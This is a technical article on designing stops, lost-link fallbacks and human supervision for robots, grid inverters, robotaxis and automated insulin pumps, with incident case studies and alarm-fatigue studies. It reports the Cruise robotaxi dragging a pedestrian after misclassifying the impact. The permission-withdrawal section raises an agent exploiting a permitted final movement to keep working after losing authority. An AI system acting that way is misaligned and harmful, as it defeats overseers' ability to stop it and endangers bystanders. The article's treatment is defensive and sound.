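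Their own formulas show the price of trusting the lane detector. Suppose both it and the obstacle detector fail. Let f1 be the probability that the lane error leads to an unsafe action, f2 the same for the obstacle error, and f3 the probability that the lane error also corrupts the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe action is then:

- f1 with a conventional safety layer
- f1 + f2·f3·(1 − f1) with a layer that uses the lane information
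- f1 + f2·(1 − f1) with no safety layer

With f1 at 0.2 and the other two at 0.5, these come to 20%, 40% and 60%. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but in this example it doubles the total from 20% to 40%. The double failure may also be more common than it sounds, because both detectors use the same sensors and one dazzled camera could mislead both.

For now, the cautious position is more convincing where AI would relax a protection, and NVIDIA's where it would add one. ISO and IEC are developing a specification for AI in functional safety, but it can't supply the missing evidence about a particular network. Meanwhile, an owner can keep a conventional layer that stops the machine based on measured distance, and let the cameras slow or stop it earlier. Fixed scanners may have no view inside a trailer, so the forklift can wait at the dock until a worker checks that the trailer is empty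 and releases the forklift. The AI could still stop it, but not send it in.

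## Choosing what happens on a stop or a lost connection

A forklift waiting at a dock is in a safe state. An arm holding a crate over a walkway, a two-legged robot and a solar plant that supplies a city are harder to stop safely. Designers have to decide beforehand how such a system stops and what it does when it loses contact with its supervisors.

### Stopping a robot arm that holds a load

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

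- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power when it stands still.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on.

Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that an arm can leave its programmed path during a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. The arm stays on its path during a category 1 stop, which matters if the path runs between two shelves.

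Suppose the arm is holding a 20 kg crate above a walkway. Industrial arms usually have brakes that springs close when the power fails, but the brakes need a moment to grip. A motor without power coasts to a stop only if no outside force acts on it, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, and gravity is such a force. If the brakes need 0.1 seconds and nothing else resists, the crate drops by

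½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m

and is moving at about 1 m/s when they catch it. Friction in the gears makes the real drop smaller.

A vacuum gripper lets go soon after its pump stops, so a stop that also cuts power to the pump could drop the crate on somebody. The builder can choose a gripper with a spring that holds it shut, or give the pump its own power supply.

| Situation | Suitable stop | Reason |
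|---|---|---|
| A person enters the area and the arm works normally | Category 2 | The motors hold the crate, and the arm can resume when the person leaves |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | Category 1 | The arm slows along its path, and the brakes then hold the crate |
| The arm no longer follows its commands | Category 0 | Braking under power would depend on the faulty part |

Universal Robots assigns the categories to its own arms in much the same way. Category 2 leaves people close to a powered arm, so a safety function has to check that the arm stays still. According to *Stop Categories*, the standards don't allow category 2 for an emergency stop.

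Buyers should check which stop category their robot uses. One manual from the robot maker ABB lists category 0 as the default for an emergency stop, although it describes category 1 as preferred. Category 0 wears out the joint brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against using it unless unavoidable.

After an emergency stop on an ABB robot, only the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand still have power. Rescuers can use them to free a trapped person, but releasing a brake may also lower a crate the robot is holding, so somebody has to support it first.

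### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. IEEE (2025), an association of engineers, warns in a study of humanoid robots that a loss of power or a large enough push could topple one at any time during operation. Pressing the emergency stop to protect somebody beside the robot could therefore make it fall on them. The fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples without bending, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s.

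A category 1 stop gives the robot time to settle before its motors lose power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes why the company added one to Digit. Agility had added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit then fell whenever communication with that controller failed. The company moved a safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when the connection fails. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until Digit has come to a safe stop. Agility still keeps every Digit in the field behind physical barriers.

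Even a category 1 stop can fail if it begins when the robot is off balance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls a state stoppable if the fallback controller can bring the robot from that state to a safe final position without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. A neural network trained in simulation estimates whether the robot's current state is stoppable.

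*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a plan for states from which the robot can't complete a safe stop. It uses two estimates, one learned from how the stop controller's attempts ended and the other based on whether the robot can still physically recover. The robot attempts the stop only if both are favourable. Otherwise, its joints only resist movement, which should soften the fall. A wrong estimate can make the robot attempt a stop it can't complete, or fall when it could have stayed standing. Because both estimates come from learned models, a builder should still keep people out of the area the robot could fall into.

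IEEE's study group suggests example levels for comparing how robots behave after an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss:

- Level 0: all components lose power immediately.
- Level 1: brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- Level 2: the robot curls up to endanger a smaller area, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: the robot observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state. At level 3-1 it keeps enough power in its joints to do this even after the main supply fails.
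- Level 4: the robot always moves in such a way that a failure won't endanger anyone, for example by keeping a posture from which it would collapse away from people.

A higher level isn't necessarily more dependable. At level 3, the robot needs working sensors, software and motors just after something has failed. At level 4 it doesn't need them then, but the requirement limits the work it can do. For example, it could hardly lean towards a person to hand over a tool.

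No published ISO safety standard covers self-balancing robots in industry. According to the proposal for one, posted by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. ISO lists a new standard, ISO 25785-1, at the committee draft stage. It covers industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't settle what a robot in a home should do. A separate second part will deal with installation in particular applications. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Until then, as IEEE notes, each manufacturer bears the full burden of proving that its robot is safe enough.

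### The Blue Cut Fire

A stop can protect a device and still harm the system around it. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage power lines and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. The worst disturbance began at 11:45 with a fault that protective equipment cleared in about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants over a wide area then cut their output by 1,178 MW, although the fault itself hadn't disconnected any of them.

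The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid, investigated with its western regional body. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss to the plants' inverters, the electronics that convert direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid. It gives three causes, with rounded figures:

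- About 700 MW went because inverters calculated a frequency of 57 Hz or less. They were set to switch off within 10 milliseconds at that level, and then stayed off for about five minutes. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.
- About 450 MW went because the voltage dropped below 90% of normal. These inverters stayed connected but stopped supplying current, and took about two minutes to return to full output.
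- About 100 MW went because of overcurrent protection on the panel side, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

The false frequency came from a sudden shift in the voltage wave. An inverter calculates frequency from how quickly the wave advances, so a shift of Δφ degrees within a measuring time T looks like a change in frequency of

Δf = Δφ / (360 × T)

If the wave slips back by 18 degrees within one cycle (1/60 of a second), the inverter calculates a drop of 3 Hz, from the normal 60 Hz to 57 Hz. Averaged over five seconds, the same slip would look like a drop of 0.01 Hz.

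The inverters were following their settings. NERC's rule listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz, and manufacturers took this as an order to disconnect. NERC recommended clarifying that plants may disconnect at that frequency if their equipment needs protection, but don't have to.

Another source of trouble was IEEE 1547, a standard for generators on local distribution networks. Its 2003 edition strongly emphasized preventing a small part of the network from staying live after it separates from the grid, which could endanger repair crews. Fast disconnection made sense for that purpose, but many manufacturers also used the standard's requirements as default settings for large plants on the transmission grid.

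After the fire, the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator that they would wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. A disturbance as short as the one at 11:45 would end long before either delay did. The restart delay would also be shortened to 150 seconds. NERC recommended that inverters that stop supplying current at low voltage return to full output within five seconds. In its simulations, a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of solar capacity to such low voltage.

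Regulators and standards bodies have since asked for more ride-through, meaning that a plant keeps operating through a short disturbance. The revision of IEEE 1547 that was in draft during NERC's investigation was published in 2018 and requires ride-through from generators on distribution networks. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had already required it from small generators in Order No. 828, which National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* lists among FERC's orders on renewable plants. In 2025 FERC approved PRC-029-1, a NERC standard that sets ride-through requirements for plants that use inverters.

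Changing one setting didn't end the problem. Another wildfire led to a loss of about 900 MW of solar output in October 2017 (NERC, *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*, 2018). In April 2023, solar output in Utah fell sharply because plants' protection and controls responded badly to a fault, according to the American Public Power Association. Old equipment is one obstacle. One manufacturer told NERC's investigators that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. A buyer should therefore specify ride-through before installation, and let a device disconnect quickly only where waiting would damage the equipment or endanger someone.

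### The Cruise collision

Unlike the inverters, which wrongly stopped, a robotaxi in San Francisco did harm by moving when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour to pull over to the kerb, with the woman trapped underneath, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She was seriously injured but survived.

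The car's fallback after some collisions was to pull over, which keeps a damaged car from blocking traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical causes, identified three errors behind the decision to pull over. The car failed to detect where the woman was, classified the frontal impact as a side impact, and didn't recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Yet it had correctly detected and tracked her before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

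Remote staff had almost no time to prevent the dragging. The car would have covered the 20 feet in 1.8 seconds at a steady 7.7 miles per hour, or in about 3.5 seconds if it accelerated evenly to that speed from a standstill. Even an alerted driver inside the car might barely have reacted by then, and a remote employee would also have had to work out that somebody was under the car.

The following month Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator NHTSA that the car might pull over when it should stay put, including after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. According to Cruise, California had suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Koopman (2024), who analysed the investigation reports, adds that many of the company's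 leaders lost their jobs and that it cut 24% of its workforce.

A designer can avoid this kind of error by requiring the car to stand still after an impact unless it can establish that nobody is underneath or in front of it. If it can't, it should stay there until a person has checked. The stopped car may block an ambulance, but a person can usually arrange to move it later.

### A procedure for a lost link

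Digit's falls show why a device needs a planned response to a lost connection. The procedure below applies to any edge agent whose permissions or limits come from elsewhere.

1. Send a heartbeat. This is a short message that the supervising computer sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still working. Each one needs a sequence number, so that the device can reject an old copy. The program that supervises the agent should generate it, because a network card may go on answering after that program has frozen.
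2. Set a timeout. If a robot expects a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and declares the link lost after 300 milliseconds of silence, it travels 0.3 m at 1 m/s before it responds. Reacting to a single missing message would cut that distance but cause many false alarms. If one message in a thousand goes missing at random, the robot would raise 864 false alarms a day. Three misses in a row would occur about once in three years. Real losses come in bursts, so the engineer has to check this on the actual network.
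3. Give each permission an expiry time. If permission to carry crates over a walkway lasts ten seconds unless the supervisor renews it, a robot that loses its link keeps that authority for ten seconds at most. The robot should start a crossing only if the remaining time is enough to complete it. It should also count the seconds on its own clock from when it requested the permission, so that neither a wrong date nor a delayed reply extends it.
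4. Keep the last valid operating limits, and never widen them because the link is down. At the van depot, the grid operator's limit of 300 kW lasts 15 minutes. If the connection fails after five, the agent keeps to 300 kW for the other ten. Returning to the depot's own ceiling of 600 kW after that could overload the transformer, so the depot and the grid operator should agree on a default in advance, such as 200 kW.
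5. Choose a fallback for each phase of the task.
6. Set rules for reconnection. The device reports its state, discards any commands that arrived late and waits for new permission. Otherwise an instruction from before the outage might start a movement after somebody has walked up to the machine.

For the arm that carries crates over a walkway, the fallbacks might look like this:

| Phase when the link fails | What the arm does |
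|---|---|
| At rest and empty | Stays still and starts nothing new |
| Gripping a crate that still rests on the shelf | Lets go and withdraws |
| Carrying a crate over the walkway | Moves slowly to the nearest set-down point if its own sensors show that the way is clear, otherwise holds still |
| Lowering a crate that already touches the pallet | Finishes lowering it, lets go and withdraws |
| Handing a crate to a person | Holds still until the person has the crate or steps away |

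The arm must store all of these movements itself. Its independent safety layer stays active throughout and overrides the fallback too if it detects a person.

### Comparing the costs of continuing, holding and stopping

Suppose a delivery cart loses its link halfway across a factory aisle. It can continue to the far side, hold its position with the power on until the link returns after five minutes, or shut down until a technician arrives after 20 minutes. A forklift passes every two minutes and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a stationary cart. On average, holding position would lead to 250 collisions per million lost links, and shutting down would lead to 1,000.

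A working cart collides in 10 of a million short crossings. But the link may have failed because of a fault in the cart's computer. If such faults cause one in ten lost links, and a faulty cart collides in 1 of 100 crossings, always continuing would cause about 1,010 collisions per million lost links, four times as many as holding.

The cart can do better if it checks its own sensors, computer and brakes before it moves. If the check finds 95% of the faults and the cart holds its position whenever it finds one, the total falls to about 83:

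| Response to the lost link | Collisions per million lost links |
|---|---|
| Shut down until a technician arrives | 1,000 |
| Hold until the link returns | 250 |
| Always continue | 1,010 |
| Continue if the self-check passes, otherwise hold | 83 |

These numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. They also give every collision the same weight, although a moving cart may hit a pedestrian. If collisions with a moving cart did about four times as much harm as those with a stationary one, holding would be just as good as using the self-check. Holding would be better still in an aisle where forklifts rarely pass.

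The same comparison leads to different choices for other systems. A grid battery can usually keep responding to frequency, because it measures the frequency itself and its response may matter most when communications are down. A medical device may have to continue a basic treatment while the patient takes over. Stopping a robot arm that is at rest with nothing in its gripper has little downside.

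### When someone withdraws permission

A machine may have to stop even though the link works and nothing is broken. A manager may cancel a job, or a site may suspend an agent after a problem with the same model elsewhere. In *Physical AI Safety*, a November 2026 article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal proposed that industrial teams define approved exit states for this case. An exit state is the condition the machine must end up in once it has lost its authority, for example with the crate on a set-down point and the arm withdrawn.

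The proposal rests on the fact that someone can interrupt a physical action partway through. Software can often cancel a half-finished database entry and restore the old one, but a robot arm that stops while carrying a crate across a walkway leaves the crate in the air. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorised.

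Many plants already have some of what they need. Gill-Lakhowal names existing safety functions, the positions that valves take when they lose power, and two industrial standards, ISA-88 for batch processes and PackML. *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?* (Labs, 2024) explains that PackML gives packaging machines a common way to report and coordinate their status. PackML distinguishes between holding, stopping and aborting, and a plant could link a withdrawal to one of these. But a standard name for a state doesn't determine where the crate goes, so the plant still has to check that each exit suits the load and the phase of the task.

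If the arm may finish a movement after losing permission, the withdrawal hasn't fully taken effect, and a badly behaved agent could use that movement to keep working. A plant can limit this risk by approving the final movement in advance as a separate, narrow permission, with a maximum duration, distance and speed. A simple trusted controller should carry it out instead of the agent, especially if the agent's behaviour was the reason for the withdrawal.

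An approved exit can still be unsafe. Cruise had built the pull-over into its cars, and the car used it in the wrong situation. Before using an exit, the machine therefore needs to check conditions such as a clear path and a free set-down point, and it needs a simpler exit for when they aren't met. Gill-Lakhowal's idea is sensible, but it is one engineer's proposal, not an industry standard, and plants will have to run their own tests to learn how well it works.

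An order withdrawing the agent's authority also has to reach the device, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out for AI on local equipment. If the link is down, the agent keeps its authority until the expiry time in step 3.

### Testing the fallback

A fallback may run only a few times a year, so ordinary operation gives little evidence of whether it works. The owner has to trigger it on purpose, first in simulation and then on the real machine with dummies in place of people.

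- Withdraw permission at random points in the task and compare the result with the approved exit, as Gill-Lakhowal recommends. By the same reasoning as in the failure-rate calculation earlier, 300 withdrawals without a bad result show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% go wrong.
- Also trigger the fallback deliberately in every phase. If closing the gripper takes 0.2 seconds of a 20-second cycle, only about three of 300 random withdrawals will fall in that phase.
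- Measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator, and record who approved the exit and what the machine was allowed to do at each moment.
- Damage the link in different ways. Delay the heartbeats, block one direction only, replay old messages, and freeze the supervising program while the network stays up.
- Replay real disturbances. After the Blue Cut Fire, inverter manufacturers fed recordings of the fault into their equipment, and one model produced a false frequency very close to its 57 Hz trip setting.
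- Supply a wrong diagnosis. A vehicle test could report a side impact while a dummy lies under the car, and the car passes only if it stays where it is.
- Start from the worst physical state, such as the heaviest load, a nearly empty battery or a robot with one foot in the air. For a four-legged robot, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* gives a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground and warns that it can be longer on slopes, so a test on a level floor isn't enough.
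- Restore the link halfway through the fallback, with old commands waiting in the queue.
- Cause another fault during the fallback. While the arm carries its crate to the set-down point, the tester can block that point, cover a sensor, or cut the main power.

In the last test, the arm should switch to a simpler fallback that needs fewer working parts. If the set-down point is blocked, it can hold the crate still under power. If the power then fails too, the spring-closed brakes and gripper have to hold the crate without electricity or software. A two-legged robot has no such fallback to keep it standing, so its tests should include falls, and the barrier around it has to be beyond the furthest point it reaches when it lands.

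## Designing the human supervisor's job

Many fallbacks require a person to act. A cart that has stopped in an aisle needs a technician, and an insulin pump that has lost its sensor may need its user to take over the dosing. That person has to notice the change, understand it and still know how to do the work, perhaps after months of the machine doing it alone. Makers of closed-loop medical devices have faced this problem for years, and some of their recalls show what can go wrong.

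### Monitors and closed loops

A hospital monitor measures a patient's pulse, breathing or blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when a value crosses a limit. It cannot deliver treatment, so treatment changes only if somebody responds. In a closed-loop device, a sensor monitors the patient, an algorithm calculates a change in treatment, and a pump or ventilator carries it out.

Suppose a patient's blood oxygen falls from 95% to 88%. A monitor would sound an alarm, and a nurse would come to look. A closed-loop ventilator instead adds oxygen until the reading is back at 94%, so the nurse may hear no alarm. This helps the patient for the moment, but if the lungs are failing, the ventilator may raise the oxygen it supplies from 30% to 60% over a few hours while the reading the nurse checks hardly changes.

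The supervisor of a closed-loop device has to watch how hard the device is working as well as the value it controls. The same applies to a robot arm that needs more and more motor current to hold a position, or a grid battery that is using the last of its charge to keep the voltage steady.

A false sensor reading can cause a monitor to call a nurse unnecessarily or fail to call one who is needed, but in a closed-loop device it can cause the wrong treatment.

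### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin systems, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and other devices that adjust treatment automatically using measurements from the patient's body. Its recommendations aren't binding. Many of them concern the moments when control passes between the device and a person:

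- Entry criteria are the information a device needs before it starts an automatic mode, such as the patient's condition and the state of the sensor.
- Exit criteria are the information it gives the user when an automatic mode ends, so that the user can take over safely.
- A fallback mode shouldn't hinder a user who wants to take control, and its designer should consider how fast that user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need.

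In the FDA's example, a sensor comes loose while a device is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. To take over, the user needs to see how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. If somebody injects 4 units of insulin by hand during the interruption and the pump has no record of it, the pump may detect high glucose a few minutes later and give a second dose.

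The guidance also names four ways in which automation can make people worse supervisors:

- Automation bias is a tendency to believe information from automation without verifying it. A patient sees a low glucose reading and eats, without a finger-prick test.
- Complacency means watching less often or less carefully because the device seems reliable. A nurse who used to check an infusion every 15 minutes starts to check it every hour.
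- Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the patient or the device because automation makes the decisions. The nurse in the ventilator example may not know that the oxygen supply has doubled.
- Skill degradation is a decline in the ability to decide and act without the device. After two years with an automated pump, a patient may no longer remember how to calculate a dose.

Telling people to pay more attention does little to solve any of these problems. If a device needs help once in a thousand hours, checking it constantly would be a poor use of a nurse's time, so some complacency is a reasonable response to a reliable machine. A designer has to assume the user isn't watching and work out how to get their attention in time.

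For that purpose, the FDA recommends that the device warn the user when it approaches its safe operating limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its goal. The device should also show its current and past modes and how much it has delivered. Delivery limits should account for the drug that the body hasn't responded to yet, which matters for insulin because of its long delay. The agency also asks manufacturers to verify that users can carry out the tasks a fallback requires.

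The guidance states that it isn't intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers who use machine learning in a control algorithm to describe the model, its training and how well the test population represents the intended patients. It also advises them to discuss their test plans with the FDA. The FDA went further in January 2025 with a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers training data, validation, the user interface and monitoring after sale. The draft applies to AI in medical devices generally, so a maker of a learned closed-loop controller has to combine the two documents.

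### Five insulin systems that lose the same sensor

Commercial insulin systems divide the work between human and machine in very different ways. Each system doses insulin using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body. ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, compares what five of these systems do when the readings stop.

| System | What it does without sensor readings | What the user has to do |
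|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a steady rate that the algorithm has set, then leaves automatic mode when a countdown ends | Enter a blood glucose value before the countdown ends |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Return to programmed rates after 20 minutes | Nothing to restore automation, which resumes with the readings |
| Omnipod 5 | Gives a steady rate that the algorithm has set, after 20 minutes | Nothing to restore automation, which resumes with the readings |
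| twiist | Returns to programmed rates within 30 minutes | Nothing to restore automation, which resumes with the readings |
| iLet | Continues to automate dosing for up to 72 hours, then stops insulin | Enter blood glucose values when prompted, and have another way to take insulin |

All five systems give some insulin at first, which suits a patient who is asleep. They differ in what the user must do later. The MiniMed's countdown makes the user check on the situation, but a user who sleeps through it loses automatic dosing until they enter a value. The Omnipod 5 requires less of its user, who may therefore go longer without noticing that the pump isn't responding to glucose.

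In the Tandem and twiist systems, the algorithm starts from the programmed rates and adjusts them, so a badly wrong rate has some chance of showing up in everyday use. The MiniMed calculates its own rate from the patient's total daily insulin, so people may not find out that the programmed rates are three years old until the pump falls back on them. In any machine whose fallback uses settings that its normal mode ignores, outdated settings can go unnoticed in this way, so somebody should review them on a fixed date.

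The iLet depends least on its user from day to day. It has no manual mode, and users can't order a dose except by announcing a meal. This removes many chances for error. But after 72 hours without a sensor, the user has to manage their diabetes another way, which they may not have practised for years. The iLet shows how much insulin it has been giving each day, which could help the user work out injection doses. ADCES says a backup plan is vital.

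Users who can't adjust the dosing may try to steer it indirectly. ADCES warns MiniMed users not to enter "fake carbs" (food they haven't eaten) to get more insulin, and iLet users not to announce meals to correct high glucose. Both workarounds increase the risk of dangerously low glucose, and false announcements also disrupt what the iLet's algorithm learns. A designer who finds such workarounds in testing should ask what users were trying to achieve and whether the device can offer a safe way to do it.

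People also need to know what the automation has already done. The traditional treatment for mild low glucose is 15 grams of carbohydrate. For patients with an automated pump, ADCES recommends 5 to 10 grams, because the pump will already have reduced or stopped insulin and the full 15 grams could send glucose far too high.

Errors can also occur when a device returns from a fallback to automatic control. According to an FDA recall record, one version of Tandem's software misjudged the glucose trend around a gap in sensor data if the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. Its screen would show that automation had resumed, and the user would have little reason to suspect the dose.

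### Why most alarms can be false

When a fallback requires a person, an alarm usually has to alert them. How quickly they respond depends partly on how many of the earlier alarms needed a response.

Suppose a monitor checks each patient every ten minutes for a dangerous change that is present in one check in 10,000. It detects 99% of real cases and sounds a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 checks, it will almost certainly detect the one real case but will also sound about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

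The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, p is how often a check falls on a real case, and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising s from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing here. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of real alarms to about 9%.

On a ward with 20 patients, this monitor would make 2,880 checks and produce about 29 false alarms a day, with a real alarm every three or four days. A nurse who learns to expect false alarms is right to do so, but will probably be slow to respond to a real one.

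Requiring two detectors to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if their errors were independent. With two detectors like this one, half of the alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch 98% of cases. But a patient who rolls over may disturb both sensors at once, so the actual gain is smaller. Waiting for several bad readings in a row also filters out brief disturbances, but it delays the alarm when the patient may need help immediately.

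### Alarm loads in hospitals

Measurements in hospitals resemble this example. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at one US hospital over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or roughly one every eight minutes. Experts examined 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

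An alarm can also be true but need no action, for example when a child's pulse rises during crying. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues filmed the care of 100 children on a general ward for about 550 hours. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action. The median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes.

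The differences between situations in that study are useful to anyone who plans a supervisor's job:

| Situation | Adjusted median response | In the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse with a single patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Patient whose earlier alarms had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

Response times also rose by about 15% with each hour of the shift. The study was observational, so it can't prove that workload or earlier false alarms caused the delays. Nurses may also have been right to finish another task first, since so few alarms needed action. Still, they responded much faster to the few alarms that clearly meant danger, which is a good reason to keep such alarms distinct.

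Hospitals have reduced alarms mostly with simple measures. *A Team-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (Dandoy et al., 2014) describes a children's transplant unit where staff set alarm limits to suit each patient, replaced electrodes daily and stopped monitoring patients who no longer needed it. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell from 180 to 40. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

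*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide et al., 2018) reports a randomised trial with a more modest result. Eight hospital units either held short daily discussions of the patients with the most alarms or continued as usual. Alarms fell for the patients whom staff discussed, but the trial found no significant reduction for the units as a whole. Discussing a few patients leaves the default alarm limits unchanged for everyone else. Changing the defaults is more likely to reduce the total number of alarms, but the hospital then has to check whether the new limits miss real emergencies.

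### False alarms that stop the treatment

A false alarm in a closed-loop device can do direct harm if the device also changes its behaviour. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports on a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that wrongly detected blockages in insulin flow. The pumps sounded an alarm and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

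It makes sense for a pump to react to a blockage, because pressure can build up behind it and release several doses at once when it clears. But this design makes treatment depend on the patient waking up. If a false alarm sounds at midnight and the patient first hears it at six, they go six hours without new insulin. A designer could have the pump check the pressure again after a few minutes and resume at a low rate if it is normal. That would need careful testing, since it could also restart delivery into a partly blocked tube.

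The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes an earlier problem with the same pump, in which software wrongly detected a motor failure, apparently in the motor that makes the pump vibrate for alerts. According to MedTech Dive, this stopped insulin delivery, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries. Users had to silence the alarm and switch to their backup method of taking insulin. A pump that can't vibrate is less able to alert its user, which is a safety concern, but stopping the insulin makes the user's need for help more urgent. If the sound still works, it would usually be safer to continue treatment and repeat an audible warning.

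### The Abbott glucose sensors

The opposite problem is a fault that produces no alarm, or the wrong one. Abbott (2025) announced in November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give readings lower than the true value. The company traced the problem to one production line. It involved about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Of these, 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

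The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* raises the number of reported serious injuries to 860 as of 7 January 2026, with the number of reported deaths unchanged. These reports don't establish how many people the fault harmed, because some patients may have become ill for other reasons and other cases may have gone unreported.

People who get a false low reading sensibly eat sugar or delay their insulin, and their glucose, which was normal or high, rises further. Abbott and the FDA both advised people to use a blood glucose meter when readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations. This advice is good but hard to follow. High glucose causes thirst and tiredness, which have many other explanations. Low glucose usually causes shaking and sweating, but some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel these signs, so their absence doesn't prove that a low reading is wrong. The sensors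 were also meant to replace routine finger-prick tests, so many users had given up the habit that would have exposed the fault.

The confusion can last even when a user seeks help. *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, a Slovenske novice article relaying a report by NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to an emergency department several times because her sensor warned of low glucose. A finger-prick test at the hospital showed a normal level. She still had not received notice of the recall.

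### What an automated pump would do with false readings

An automated pump makes this fault harder to see. As of July 2026, four of the five systems that ADCES compares can use Libre 3 Plus sensors, although one of Tandem's two pumps can't. Tandem Diabetes Care's *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus Sensor Readings on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* explains that the pump receives a reading every minute and adjusts insulin every five minutes based on the glucose level it predicts.

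Suppose a sensor always reads 80 mg/dL too low. Someone who doses by hand has a true level of 130 and sees 50, which is alarming enough to prompt a finger-prick test. An automated pump responds to the 50 by reducing or stopping insulin. The true level rises, and the reading rises with it, until the pump has brought the reading back to its target:

true glucose = target + sensor error

With a target of 110, the true glucose level settles at about 190 while the screen shows 110, which looks to the user like excellent control. The controller has removed the abnormal reading that would have warned them. Real sensor errors vary over time, and the pump can't hold glucose perfectly steady, but the tendency is the same.

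The error still shows in the amount of insulin delivered. If a patient normally needs 24 units of background insulin a day and the pump has given 10, something has changed in the patient or the sensor. Some systems make limited use of this. After a prolonged suspension of insulin, the Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm that tells the user to check their blood glucose, and delivers insulin at a steady rate until the user clears the alarm. The MiniMed can also switch to a steady rate when its algorithm has delivered the minimum for too long.

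These checks work best just after a large error begins. Once the true glucose level has settled at 190, the pump may be giving a small, regular amount of insulin that triggers neither check. The user would be more likely to notice the error with a display that compares the last day's insulin with the usual amount, or with a finger-prick test soon after each sensor change.

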